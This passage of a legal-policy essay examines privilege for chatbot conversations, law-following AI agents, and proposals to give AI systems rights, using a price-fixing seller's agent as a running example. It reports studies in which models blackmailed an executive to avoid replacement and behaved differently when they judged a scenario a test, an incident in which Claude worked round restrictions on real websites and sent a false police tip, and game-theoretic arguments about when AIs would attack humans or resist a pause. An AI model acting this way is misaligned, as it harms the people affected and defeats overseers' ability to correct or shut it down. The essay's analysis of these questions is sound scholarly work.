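A second protection, the work-product doctrine, covers material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit or prosecution, such as notes and draft arguments. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) so that each side could prepare its case in some privacy. Work-product protection is harder to lose by accident than attorney-client privilege. Showing a friend a privileged letter usually ends the privilege, but showing the friend your trial notes ends their protection only if the notes are then likely to reach your opponent. But an opponent in a civil case can obtain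 ordinary work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. A lawyer's opinions and theories get much stronger protection.

### Interpreters, accountants and trainees

A client who talks to a lawyer's paralegal has the same privilege as one who talks to the lawyer. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an American appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a law firm with a client's finances, comparing him to an interpreter. The outsider has to be "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the client's consultation with the lawyer. Later courts have often been stricter. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the same appeals court refused to protect a company lawyer's conversations with an investment banker, even if they had significantly helped him advise his client.

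English courts put more weight on supervision. In *Wheeler v Le Marchant* (1881), the Court of Appeal said the privilege covers what a client tells a clerk or subordinate who acts in the solicitor's place and under the solicitor's direction. A client can therefore speak freely to a trainee. But the court refused to protect a surveyor's reports to the solicitors, because nobody expected litigation when he wrote them. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court also declined to extend the privilege to accountants who give the same tax advice as lawyers.

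An AI agent that works inside a law firm, where a solicitor sets its tasks and checks its answers, looks more like the trainee than the surveyor. The main difference is that a trainee, unlike the agent, can lose their career for leaking a client's secrets. This seems less important than it sounds, because the supervising solicitor faces the same risk.

### The defendant who consulted Claude

Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in Manhattan, issued the first American ruling on a client's own use of a chatbot in *United States v. Heppner*. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. He typed in some information from his lawyers and later shared the reports with them,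 but they hadn't told him to use Claude. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home in November 2025.

Rakoff let the prosecutors read Heppner's conversations with Claude. He thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat attorney-client privilege. He also found that the conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. He thought it was less clear whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but noted that Claude disclaims giving any. Heppner couldn't make the documents privileged by sharing them with his lawyers afterwards. The work-product claim failed because the lawyers hadn't written or requested the documents, and the documents didn't reflect their strategy.

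The reasoning about confidentiality goes too far. People routinely email their lawyers through companies that store the messages and must comply with warrants, and nobody thinks this makes the emails public. The disclaimer is also weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since it only shows what Anthropic is willing to take responsibility for.

Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like the accountant in *Kovel*. Lawyers now have a reason to email every new client recommending an AI tool. That would be useful if they chose a confidential one, but it is odd that the same conversation could have a different legal status because of the email.

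### People who act as their own lawyers

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected another person's use of AI. Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Patti (2026) refused because the company had missed the deadline, the material was irrelevant or not worth the burden of producing, and it was her work product in any event. He held that she hadn't waived that protection by using ChatGPT, because such programs are "tools, not persons" and what she disclosed was unlikely to reach an adversary. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that he didn't address lawyer-client privilege, so the two rulings conflict less than people often suppose.

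Dominguez Braswell (2026) gives the fullest reasoning in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, a discrimination case that Archie Morgan brought against his former employer without a lawyer. She noted that the federal civil rule protects material prepared by a "party", and that in 1970 its drafters had extended it beyond lawyers' work. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and because he had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas Morgan was representing himself. She also compared AI tools to Gmail, whose users don't give up all privacy by letting Google store their messages. But she made Morgan name any AI tool he had used on the employer's confidential documents, because the employer needed to know where those documents had gone.

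Two state judges followed in June. In *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) found this reasoning persuasive and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, but warned him about his use of AI in court papers. A day earlier, in *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court had protected ChatGPT conversations by a businessman who had lawyers. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reports that Dorfman still ordered disclosure of the case documents entered into ChatGPT. The Texas Lawbook cautions that his ruling is a non-final minute entry.

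| Case | Judge | Did the AI user have a lawyer? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* (criminal) | Rakoff | Yes | No privilege or work product |
| *Warner* | Patti | No | Work product |
| *Morgan* | Dominguez Braswell | No | Work product, but not the tool's name |
| *Tate Group* | Dorfman | Yes | Several chats were work product |
| *Assini* | Fischer | No | Subpoena quashed |

All five are trial-court rulings. None of them held that a conversation with a chatbot comes within lawyer-client privilege.

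The seller's question on Monday has a fair chance of counting as work product, because she had just read the log and had good reason to expect a prosecution. But investigators might still use a search warrant to get the conversation from OpenAI or another provider. Roth and Wexler describe *United States v. Kim*, in which a Manhattan judge refused in June 2026 to block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT conversations. Privilege doesn't stop investigators from seizing material, although it can limit what they may read afterwards.

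### A lawyer's own agent

Suppose the seller hires a lawyer, who has an AI agent sort 6,000 messages between the five sellers' agents and draft a chronology. Even Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, accepts that ordinary privilege and work-product rules apply when AI assists a lawyer, so the lawyer needs no special rule for AI. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that *Heppner* left open whether a lawyer's own use of AI is protected.

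In a footnote in *Heppner* that might worry lawyers, Rakoff wrote that Heppner had waived privilege over anything his lawyers told him that he then typed into Claude, as if he had shared it with any other third party. Applied literally, this could also waive privilege when a lawyer pastes a client's story into a public chatbot. Legal databases are a better comparison. A lawyer's searches can reveal a client's problem to the database's owner, but courts have generally treated such research as privileged. Privilege therefore probably survives when a lawyer uses a business account whose terms forbid training and disclosure. Using a free account for this would be careless even if courts still upheld the privilege.

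Expert witnesses are treated differently because the other side is entitled to test how they reached their opinions. Spencer Fane reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered a party in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* to hand over prompts its expert had used to narrow down documents, but that the order was on hold in July while a district judge considered an objection. A district judge has now held that prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), which also reports that nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. If an economist will testify from the 6,000 messages, the seller's lawyer should save every prompt used to sort them.

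### Facts that the agent passes on

An agent may send a client's facts to several other companies during one task. To estimate the seller's possible fine, for example, the lawyer's agent might type "penalty for agreeing $900 minimum on oak tables with four rivals" into a search engine, where a sensible trainee would search only for price-fixing penalties. It might also send part of the log to a translation service because one rival writes in Polish, and save a summary in an online document.

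The translation service has the best claim to protection, since it does the job of the interpreter in *Kovel*. Courts have also accepted online documents in privileged communications without asking whether they were necessary. The search has a more doubtful claim because it disclosed unnecessary details. But the privilege belongs to the client, and Roth and Wexler note that a lawyer's unauthorised disclosure usually doesn't waive it. A stray query by the lawyer's agent should be treated the same way if the lawyer took reasonable steps to prevent it.

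The order in Morgan's case suggests what those steps could be, although it was written to protect the other side's documents. Dominguez Braswell barred both parties from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibited training on that information. The contract also had to prohibit the provider from sharing the information unless sharing was essential to the service and the recipient accepted equally strict duties. It had to let the user have the information deleted, and the user had to keep written proof of these terms. A developer could build an agent that sends client facts only to services that meet this standard and asks the lawyer about any others.

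Work-product protection would probably survive all three disclosures, since none of the recipients is the seller's opponent. It might not survive if the agent explained her defence when it wrote to the rivals' agents asking for their logs, because any of those rivals could become a witness against her.

### Does a privilege need a trusted human?

Sam Altman has called for an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Robbins rejects the idea. In his view, recognised privileges share four features: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the listener, a communication made for the protected purpose, and a public benefit large enough to justify losing the evidence. AI systems hold no licence and owe no professional duties, and their providers can change the terms of service. He compares them to calculators, which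 can do an accountant's sums without anyone proposing a privilege for their use.

He points to *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist privilege after finding near-uniform support in state law and a clinical consensus that treatment depends on confidentiality. No comparable evidence exists for chatbots. He also warns that litigants could make damaging material privileged by passing it through a chatbot.

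This is a strong case against a new privilege for everything people tell AI, but a weaker one against applying existing privileges. Spouses have a privilege without professional duties or licences. An interpreter can be covered by lawyer-client privilege even without either, because of the client's relationship with the lawyer. A client who uses a chatbot to prepare for a meeting with her lawyer has the same relationship.

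Roth and Wexler build on this point and want courts to apply the existing test for communications with non-lawyers rather than create a new AI privilege. The test is whether an exchange was necessary to help the client get legal services from their lawyer. The client would have to prove this, for example with a statement from the lawyer. It wouldn't matter whether the client or the lawyer had decided to use the chatbot, since the court in *Kovel* saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer finds and one the client brings along. Roth and Wexler also want courts to apply the existing work-product rules to litigants' own exchanges with AI, whether or not they have a lawyer. If this turned out badly, courts and legislators could change the law openly.

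They reject the argument that a chatbot is merely a tool like an online notepad, because people also consult it for expertise. Treating it as a notepad would protect even pointless prompts. They concede that Heppner might have lost under their test too.

Supporters of protecting these conversations are concerned about the shortage of legal help. Public defenders in San Francisco have risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases, and some people accused of minor crimes have no lawyer. If such a defendant uses AI to plan his cross-examination of a witness, prosecutors who read the conversation learn his strategy before trial. They normally couldn't get the same notes from a defense lawyer.

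The work-product half of the proposal is persuasive, at least in civil cases, where the rule's text supports it, though the Fifth Circuit refuses to protect material that clients prepare themselves. The necessity test is less certain to help. Courts developed it for lawyers who lacked a skill, such as a foreign language, while an overworked public defender lacks time. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting. That is true, but a judge who follows *Ackert* may still find that a chatbot was helpful without being necessary.

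A larger problem is that people without lawyers get only work-product protection, and only once they expect litigation. If the seller had asked a chatbot on Friday whether her agent might lawfully discuss prices with rivals, neither work-product protection nor attorney-client privilege would have covered her. She would have had more protection if she had waited to ask until after the agent broke the law.

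### Records that nobody kept

Technical design may protect users more reliably than courts do, because no court can order a provider to produce a conversation that no longer exists. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. The users weren't parties to the case. Robbins wants legislators to limit how much sensitive data providers collect and to require encryption and short default retention periods. If a model ran entirely on the seller's own computer, its provider would have no conversations to hand over.

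These measures have limits. The FBI found Heppner's documents in his home, so deleting Anthropic's copies wouldn't have protected him. Judges can also suspend deletion, as happened to OpenAI for several months in 2025. And automatic deletion has to be in place before an investigation starts, or it may count as destroying evidence.

### Someone for the agent to ask

An agent may face a legal question before its principal does. When a rival's agent proposed the $900 minimum, the seller's agent could have asked a confidential human adviser about it before answering. Companies already have legal departments that employees can consult with such questions, and in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court held that the company's privilege protected what employees told its lawyers.

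Employees need confidentiality partly because they fear for their jobs, a reason that doesn't apply to an agent. But the seller might be deterred, and could switch the feature off if the agent's questions might later be used against her. So any privilege should be hers, with the agent's question treated as her own request for advice. This would work if the agent asked her lawyer. But a small business seldom has a lawyer available on a Sunday evening, so the adviser would more likely work for the provider, which might claim the privilege for itself and keep the advice from her. An agent that doubts whether a task is legal should pause and tell its principal, whoever else it consults.

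### Candour and evidence

Confidentiality would give the seller a reason to describe the whole problem. If she leaves out that she suspected the deal for three weeks, the chatbot may tell her she has nothing to worry about. A frank conversation could persuade her to stop the scheme and report it before her rivals do. It is uncertain how many people would behave differently, since users already disclose sensitive information to services without any privilege, as Robbins notes. They may disclose less as more of them see chats read out in court.

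Broad protection would also hide evidence about the AI itself. The widow suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University would struggle to show what ChatGPT told the gunman without a record of their conversation. The exception for help with crimes might let her obtain it, but that exception wouldn't obviously help someone investigating an agent that gave dangerously bad advice to an innocent user. Robbins thinks an AI privilege would mainly shield providers from scrutiny. The privilege should therefore belong to the user, who could waive it to complain about the provider. The provider shouldn't be able to invoke it to protect itself.

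Developers could store requests for legal advice separately from the log of what the agent did, so that investigators could read the log without opening the requests. Providers would have a reason to keep the records separate if courts protected only the advice. If one privileged question protected a whole session, they would instead have a reason to add a legal question to every task.

Tying protection to a provider's contract would reward providers that promise not to train on conversations or share them. It would also favour people who can pay. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her order would rule out most free and cheap AI tools for confidential documents, and that accounts that meet her conditions might cost more than someone without a lawyer could afford.

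## Duties without rights, and rights for the agent itself

Suppose the $900 price proposal reaches the furniture seller's agent while she is asleep and there is no lawyer to ask. Under current law, the consequences depend on what she knew and what her provider could have prevented. Some scholars want the law to apply directly to the agent. One proposal would give it duties without rights, while another would give it rights, partly so that it has something to lose.

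### Agents built to refuse

Modern law directs its commands only at humans, even when it regulates companies. A dog that bites someone hasn't broken the law, though its owner may have. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing this for AI agents that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. The law would treat such an agent as a legal actor, meaning an entity that has legal duties even if it has no rights, but not as a legal person.

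Fines can't deter software, so the proposal depends on developers building agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals order or reward it. The seller's agent would still bargain hard for her, but it would turn down the price deal.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and weighs the penalty for breaking the law against the benefit. A henchman would often behave lawfully, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. But it would accept the $900 minimum if it judged that nobody was likely to notice. Many people obey the law partly out of respect for it, which a henchman lacks. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for henchmen. Current criminal law probably makes that market bigger, because a seller who never learns what her agent agreed to is usually innocent.

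O'Keefe and colleagues' argument is strongest for government. An official who wants to do something illegal normally needs subordinates to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. A government staffed by AI agents that would break the law on command would lose that protection. Lawsuits afterwards are a weak substitute, since immunity rules often shield the state and its officials. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require anyone who wants to use an agent in such a high-stakes role to show beforehand that it follows the law. They are unsure whether other uses justify the same requirement.

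They care most that agents obey basic tort law and the central parts of criminal and constitutional law. They don't want agents to obey every law perfectly, and an agent could sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. Today's models can read statutes in ordinary language and look up cases, so a developer can train an agent to follow the law in general.

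### Actual duties and borrowed ones

Legal alignment is the study of how to design AI systems that operate in line with legal rules, principles and methods. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) describes two ways to give an agent legal rules to follow. A developer can train it to act as the law would require of a human in its place, whether or not that law applies to software. Alternatively, legislators can amend the law to bind the agent.

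California and New York already use the human standard in their laws on the most advanced models, though the duties still fall on developers. The risks these laws cover include conduct by a model that, if a human committed it, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft".

An actual duty would fill a recurring gap, since it is doubtful that software can commit a wrong. If the seller's agent had its own duty not to fix prices, a court could find a breach and then decide whether to attribute it to the seller. However, legislators could get much the same result by making principals liable for anything that would be a wrong if a human employee did it. That seems simpler, and nobody would have to settle whether software can owe a duty.

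The borrowed standard is hard to apply to most serious crimes because they require a state of mind, so a court has to decide what the imaginary human knew and wanted. Kolt and colleagues accept that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems under either approach.

The standard could also give agents human freedoms along with human duties. A sales manager is allowed to take his pricing skill to a rival. If the law treated an agent like that manager, the agent could take the nine-day rule to every furniture maker in the country, without anyone having asked whether the reasons for the manager's freedom apply to software. Asking "Would this be a crime if a human did it?" is a good way to decide what an agent must not do, but a poor way to decide what it may do.

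### How agents behave when cheating pays

In experiments reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they could give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent were honest. In later experiments, including one on reporting income for tax, participants wrote instructions for either a human or a language model. The models carried out instructions to cheat fully far more often than the humans did.

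Those results support the worry about henchmen, although the stakes were small and the models are now old. They also raise a problem for O'Keefe and colleagues, because prohibitions that named the particular kind of cheating reduced it but usually didn't end it. A general disposition to obey the law would have to work at least as well as those specific prohibitions, in thousands of situations that no developer had listed.

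In *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested something closer to crime. They had 16 models handle email in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent, though nobody had asked for blackmail. In another version, Claude stated whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed him in about 55 per cent of runs when it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent when it said it was a test. A regulator that licensed agents based on a test would need to account for that difference.

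In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. A person who did this knowingly could be in serious trouble, but one who thought the website was part of an exercise probably wouldn't be. Applying this human standard to the model would mean deciding which of these people it resembled.

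The report doesn't measure legal compliance directly, because restrictions on a test aren't laws. But an agent that treats a barrier as a problem to solve is very different from one that turns down a profitable deal because it is illegal.

### Which law, and who reads it

Suppose the seller's agent is designed to obey the law, and a customer in Munich orders a table. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply: where the AI system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects live. Someone also has to choose how the agent interprets statutes, because following the literal text sometimes gives a different result from following the law's purpose.

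Courts also overturn earlier rulings. After the March 2026 ruling against Perplexity, a cautious agent might have refused to shop on Amazon until an appeals court overturned the ruling in August, although its users were probably entitled to send it there. Each such refusal denies a user a lawful option, and the user can't easily appeal. In practice, the developer's lawyers would decide what the law means for millions of people.

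This is a good reason to limit the duty to serious and fairly clear wrongs, as O'Keefe and colleagues are inclined to do. The duty would clearly cover price fixing, but the agent can leave the seller to decide whether to break a contract.

A law-following agent also follows bad laws. Kolt and colleagues base their case on the legitimacy of laws that democracies make through open and accountable processes, and they call legal alignment a minimum that other methods should add to. In a country that bans criticism of its leader, a law-following agent might refuse to help a dissident write a leaflet.

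Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents will be subject to law in practice, will use it by making contracts and perhaps going to court, and will help to write, interpret and enforce it. AI systems can already draft legislation and produce opinions like a judge's. Kolt expects humans and AI to reshape the law together, and hopes that humans keep control of the process. In the longer term, if agents help to write the rules that bind them, training them to obey those rules protects people less than it seems to.

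### A game that both sides lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that duties alone can control future AI systems that plan over long periods, do most work about as well as people, and have goals that people don't want them to have. The owner of such a system has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the law would help the owner do so. Threatening the system with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

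The model is a game between "humans" and "AIs" in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutdown and retraining as well as violence. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The numbers measure how well each side does.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
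| AIs ignore | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If humans ignore, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own move alone.

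Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains resources, that attacks destroy resources, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that attacks by both sides destroy the most. They acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game.

Promising AIs that nobody will delete them is an obvious remedy, but in the model it helps only if AIs get more than 1,000 when they obey, so that they do better by obeying than by rebelling, and humans still get more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, AIs could get 1,500 and humans 3,500. But if a lone attacker would have gained only 3,999, no division meets both conditions. The promise is also hard to believe, because humans give something up every day they keep it and they can repeal it.

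### What trade would change

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the basic rights that companies have: to make contracts, hold property, and sue people who injure them. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it could use as it liked. If the AI had no property rights, its owner could take the computing time back.

Humans and AIs can't just sign a contract not to attack each other, because if the AIs broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the claim. But a court can enforce small deals, such as a contract for one vaccine and then another for the next.

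In the model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. A surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000 but ends the deals, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking. So neither side has a reason to attack if it expects the other to keep trading.

Some evidence from human affairs supports this. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with one another. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another and still went to war in 1914.

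With these rights, the furniture seller's agent would be a contractor with its own bank account. It could refuse her work, keep its fee, and sue her if she didn't pay. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, as soon as AIs can reliably use them to their own benefit, because they think this would show future systems that humans mean to cooperate, not because the seller needs it. Present systems sometimes make bad bargains. In one incident they cite, a customer talked a chatbot into 80 per cent off an £8,000 order.

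### Which assumptions carry the result

The result depends heavily on how long the trade lasts and how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. With their own numbers, more rounds may never be enough. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, endless trade is worth 3/*d* in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that each deal is the last would reduce the expected value of trade to 3,000, and attacking would be the better choice. The result survives if the deals are frequent or if the gains from them keep growing, as they might in a booming economy, but that is a demanding extra assumption.

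The model also treats an attack as worth 5,000 in total, whenever it comes. In the three-round version in the paper's appendix, cooperating throughout earns 12 and attacking earns 10. But an AI that cooperated for two rounds, kept the 8 it had gained and then attacked would have 18. Each side would expect this and want to strike first, so cooperation could break down from the last round backwards. In the main model, Salib and Goldstein avoid a last round by assuming that nobody knows when the game will end.

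Even when rights work as intended, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and compare the game to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the other. In this game, if long-run trade is worth *V* to each side, trading is the better choice when the chance that the other side will also trade exceeds 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

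| Value of long-run trade to each side | Trust needed before trading is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Getting just past 5,000 is therefore far from enough in practice, because each side would still have to be almost certain that the other wouldn't attack. Rights could help create that trust, but so could anything else that makes an attack less likely to succeed. Salib and Goldstein suggest technology that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

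Humans must also have something to sell. Because of comparative advantage, they may, even to an AI that could do the work itself. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power stations and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

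Salib and Goldstein's most important assumption is that conflict between humans and AI is almost certain if AI has no rights. They conclude that rights can't make conflict more likely, only postpone it, though they accept that a richer AI might win a later war that it would have lost at the start. But if developers can train AI systems to accept being switched off, peace is the default, and rights would give resources to systems that weren't going to attack. Their argument therefore best fits a world in which training has partly failed. Nobody can rule that out, but it is an odd reason to give rights to systems whose training has worked.

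They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because AIs with these powers would frighten people into attacking first. The rights AIs did receive would come with duties, such as reporting how they used computing power and staying away from weapons and political influence. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or its licence to do certain work. The penalty would depend on how much the breach helped the AI gain power, since a breach might cause no immediate harm.

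### A reputation to lose

Wulf Kaal argues that the risk of losing a good record can, under certain conditions, discourage misconduct by an agent that has earned one, even if the agent owns no property. His article *Should an Intelligent Agent Have Legal Rights?*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), sets aside the question in its title.

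The record might also make the agent accept a temporary pause. Suppose the furniture seller's agent has completed 4,000 orders with excellent ratings, and the marketplace wants to suspend it for two weeks to investigate the invented customers. According to Kaal, accepting the pause is better for the agent if it keeps its record and whatever it needs to resume, if enough of its goals can wait, and if getting caught resisting would mean losing the record.

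To illustrate these conditions roughly, suppose the record is worth 100 to the agent and a two-week pause reduces that value by 5. If the agent resists the pause, it has a 60 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything, so it can expect to keep 40. If it accepts, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone wrongly deletes the record during the pause, it can expect 90 minus 5, or 85, so it should accept. But if the chance of wrongful deletion rises to 58 per cent, accepting is worth only 37, and the agent does better to resist. A pause with no end date can also make resisting the better choice, because the loss from waiting keeps growing.

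Kaal therefore cares about who can stop a wrongful deletion, which could be an honest mistake or the act of someone who would benefit. The seller's provider, for instance, might want to retire a trusted old agent so that customers buy the new one. An independent body that held a copy of the record would be a modest safeguard, and much easier to create than a right to own property.

The argument depends on the agent wanting to keep its record, and software has that goal only if its training or instructions supply it. Giving it that goal is risky, because an agent that cares about its ratings may hide mistakes to protect them. The threat of a bad record is also weak if the same model can come back under a new name with a clean one. Preventing this would require agents to have lasting identities, which developers of badly behaved agents would have little reason to support. For now, the record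 matters more to the people behind the agent, who lose customers when it gets bad reviews.

### Rights and the off-switch

If the seller's agent owned property and could sue people who damaged it, switching it off might be unlawful. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to this worry by arguing that the law could balance an AI's rights against human safety and give it due process, as human rights law does for people. A shutdown procedure would then be at least as safe and workable as it is when the law treats AI as an object.

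That may be true of a careful procedure for a slow problem, but an agent emptying bank accounts needs to stop before anyone holds a hearing. The law would therefore have to allow an immediate pause and a review afterwards. This fits Kaal's conditions quite well, provided the pause preserves everything the agent needs to restart.

Salib and Goldstein expect humans to override AIs' rights if AIs do something frightening, and think this would matter less morally than overriding a person's rights. This creates a problem for their theory, in which rights are supposed to reassure AIs that humans won't attack. Rights are less reassuring if everyone knows that humans will withdraw those rights in an emergency. Stronger rights would be more reassuring but would leave people with less control.

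*Against Coercion* (2026) argues for the stronger rights. It would let an AI legally own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and would make this property as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper expects AIs to keep to the bargain partly because the bargain would also protect them from one another. That would be an enormous concession to base on a prediction. If the prediction were wrong, people would already have given up control of the weights and computing resources, which is the easiest means of correcting the mistake.

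### Agents with empty pockets

Rights for agents could also protect the companies that make them from liability. Suppose the seller's agent is a legal person with $200 in its account, and it falsely accuses a rival of selling chairs that collapse. The rival wins $40,000 in court but collects only $200, because the developer and the seller both say the agent is the one liable. People already use companies with hardly any assets to avoid liability, and an agent would be cheaper to set up than a company.

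Legislators could require agents to carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers. They could also keep the developer and principal liable alongside the agent, which seems the better protection because they are the ones who can prevent the next accusation. O'Keefe and colleagues intend the duties they propose to add to human liability, not replace it. Their proposal could still help a developer argue in court that an agent certified as law-following must have been carefully built.

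Gervais and Nay see no need for the agent to be a legal subject. They treat legal status, attribution and governance as separate questions, so a court can attribute an agent's conduct to a human without first deciding the agent's legal status. This is surely enough for the furniture seller's agent, but it works less well for a system that has no identifiable principal because it has copied itself onto rented servers and pays its own bills.

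### Laws against AI personhood

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that courts and legislatures have treated AI systems as objects wherever they have decided the question. An object can appear in the name of a case without having rights. For example, in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court was deciding who owned the wine.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish legal persons that the law creates and can abolish, such as companies, from human beings, whom the law recognises and whose basic rights don't depend on statute. Salib and Goldstein's contract and property rights are the kind companies have, and granting them to an AI wouldn't imply that it has dignity or a right to life. Alexander and colleagues think that treating some future systems as objects will strain the law, for example when people want to marry a robot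 companion or leave it their money.

Several American states have moved to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 against granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognising the personhood of AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather or astronomical objects. The lists in the Idaho and Utah laws suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rights for nature as about rights for AI. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 deals only with AI. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and hold people responsible for harm the systems cause.

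Such laws rule out Salib and Goldstein's plan in the states that have them, unless a later legislature repeals them. But they may not stop someone from setting up an ordinary company and letting software run it, a possibility that the law professor Shawn Bayern has explored for years. The company would hold the property and sign the contracts, and the software would make the decisions.

The bans also allow agents to have duties but no rights. A statute could require the furniture seller's agent to refuse the $900 deal without calling the agent a person, particularly if the statute placed the legal duty on the developer and held the agent to the standard of a law-abiding human. Ohio's approach of holding people responsible would support this.
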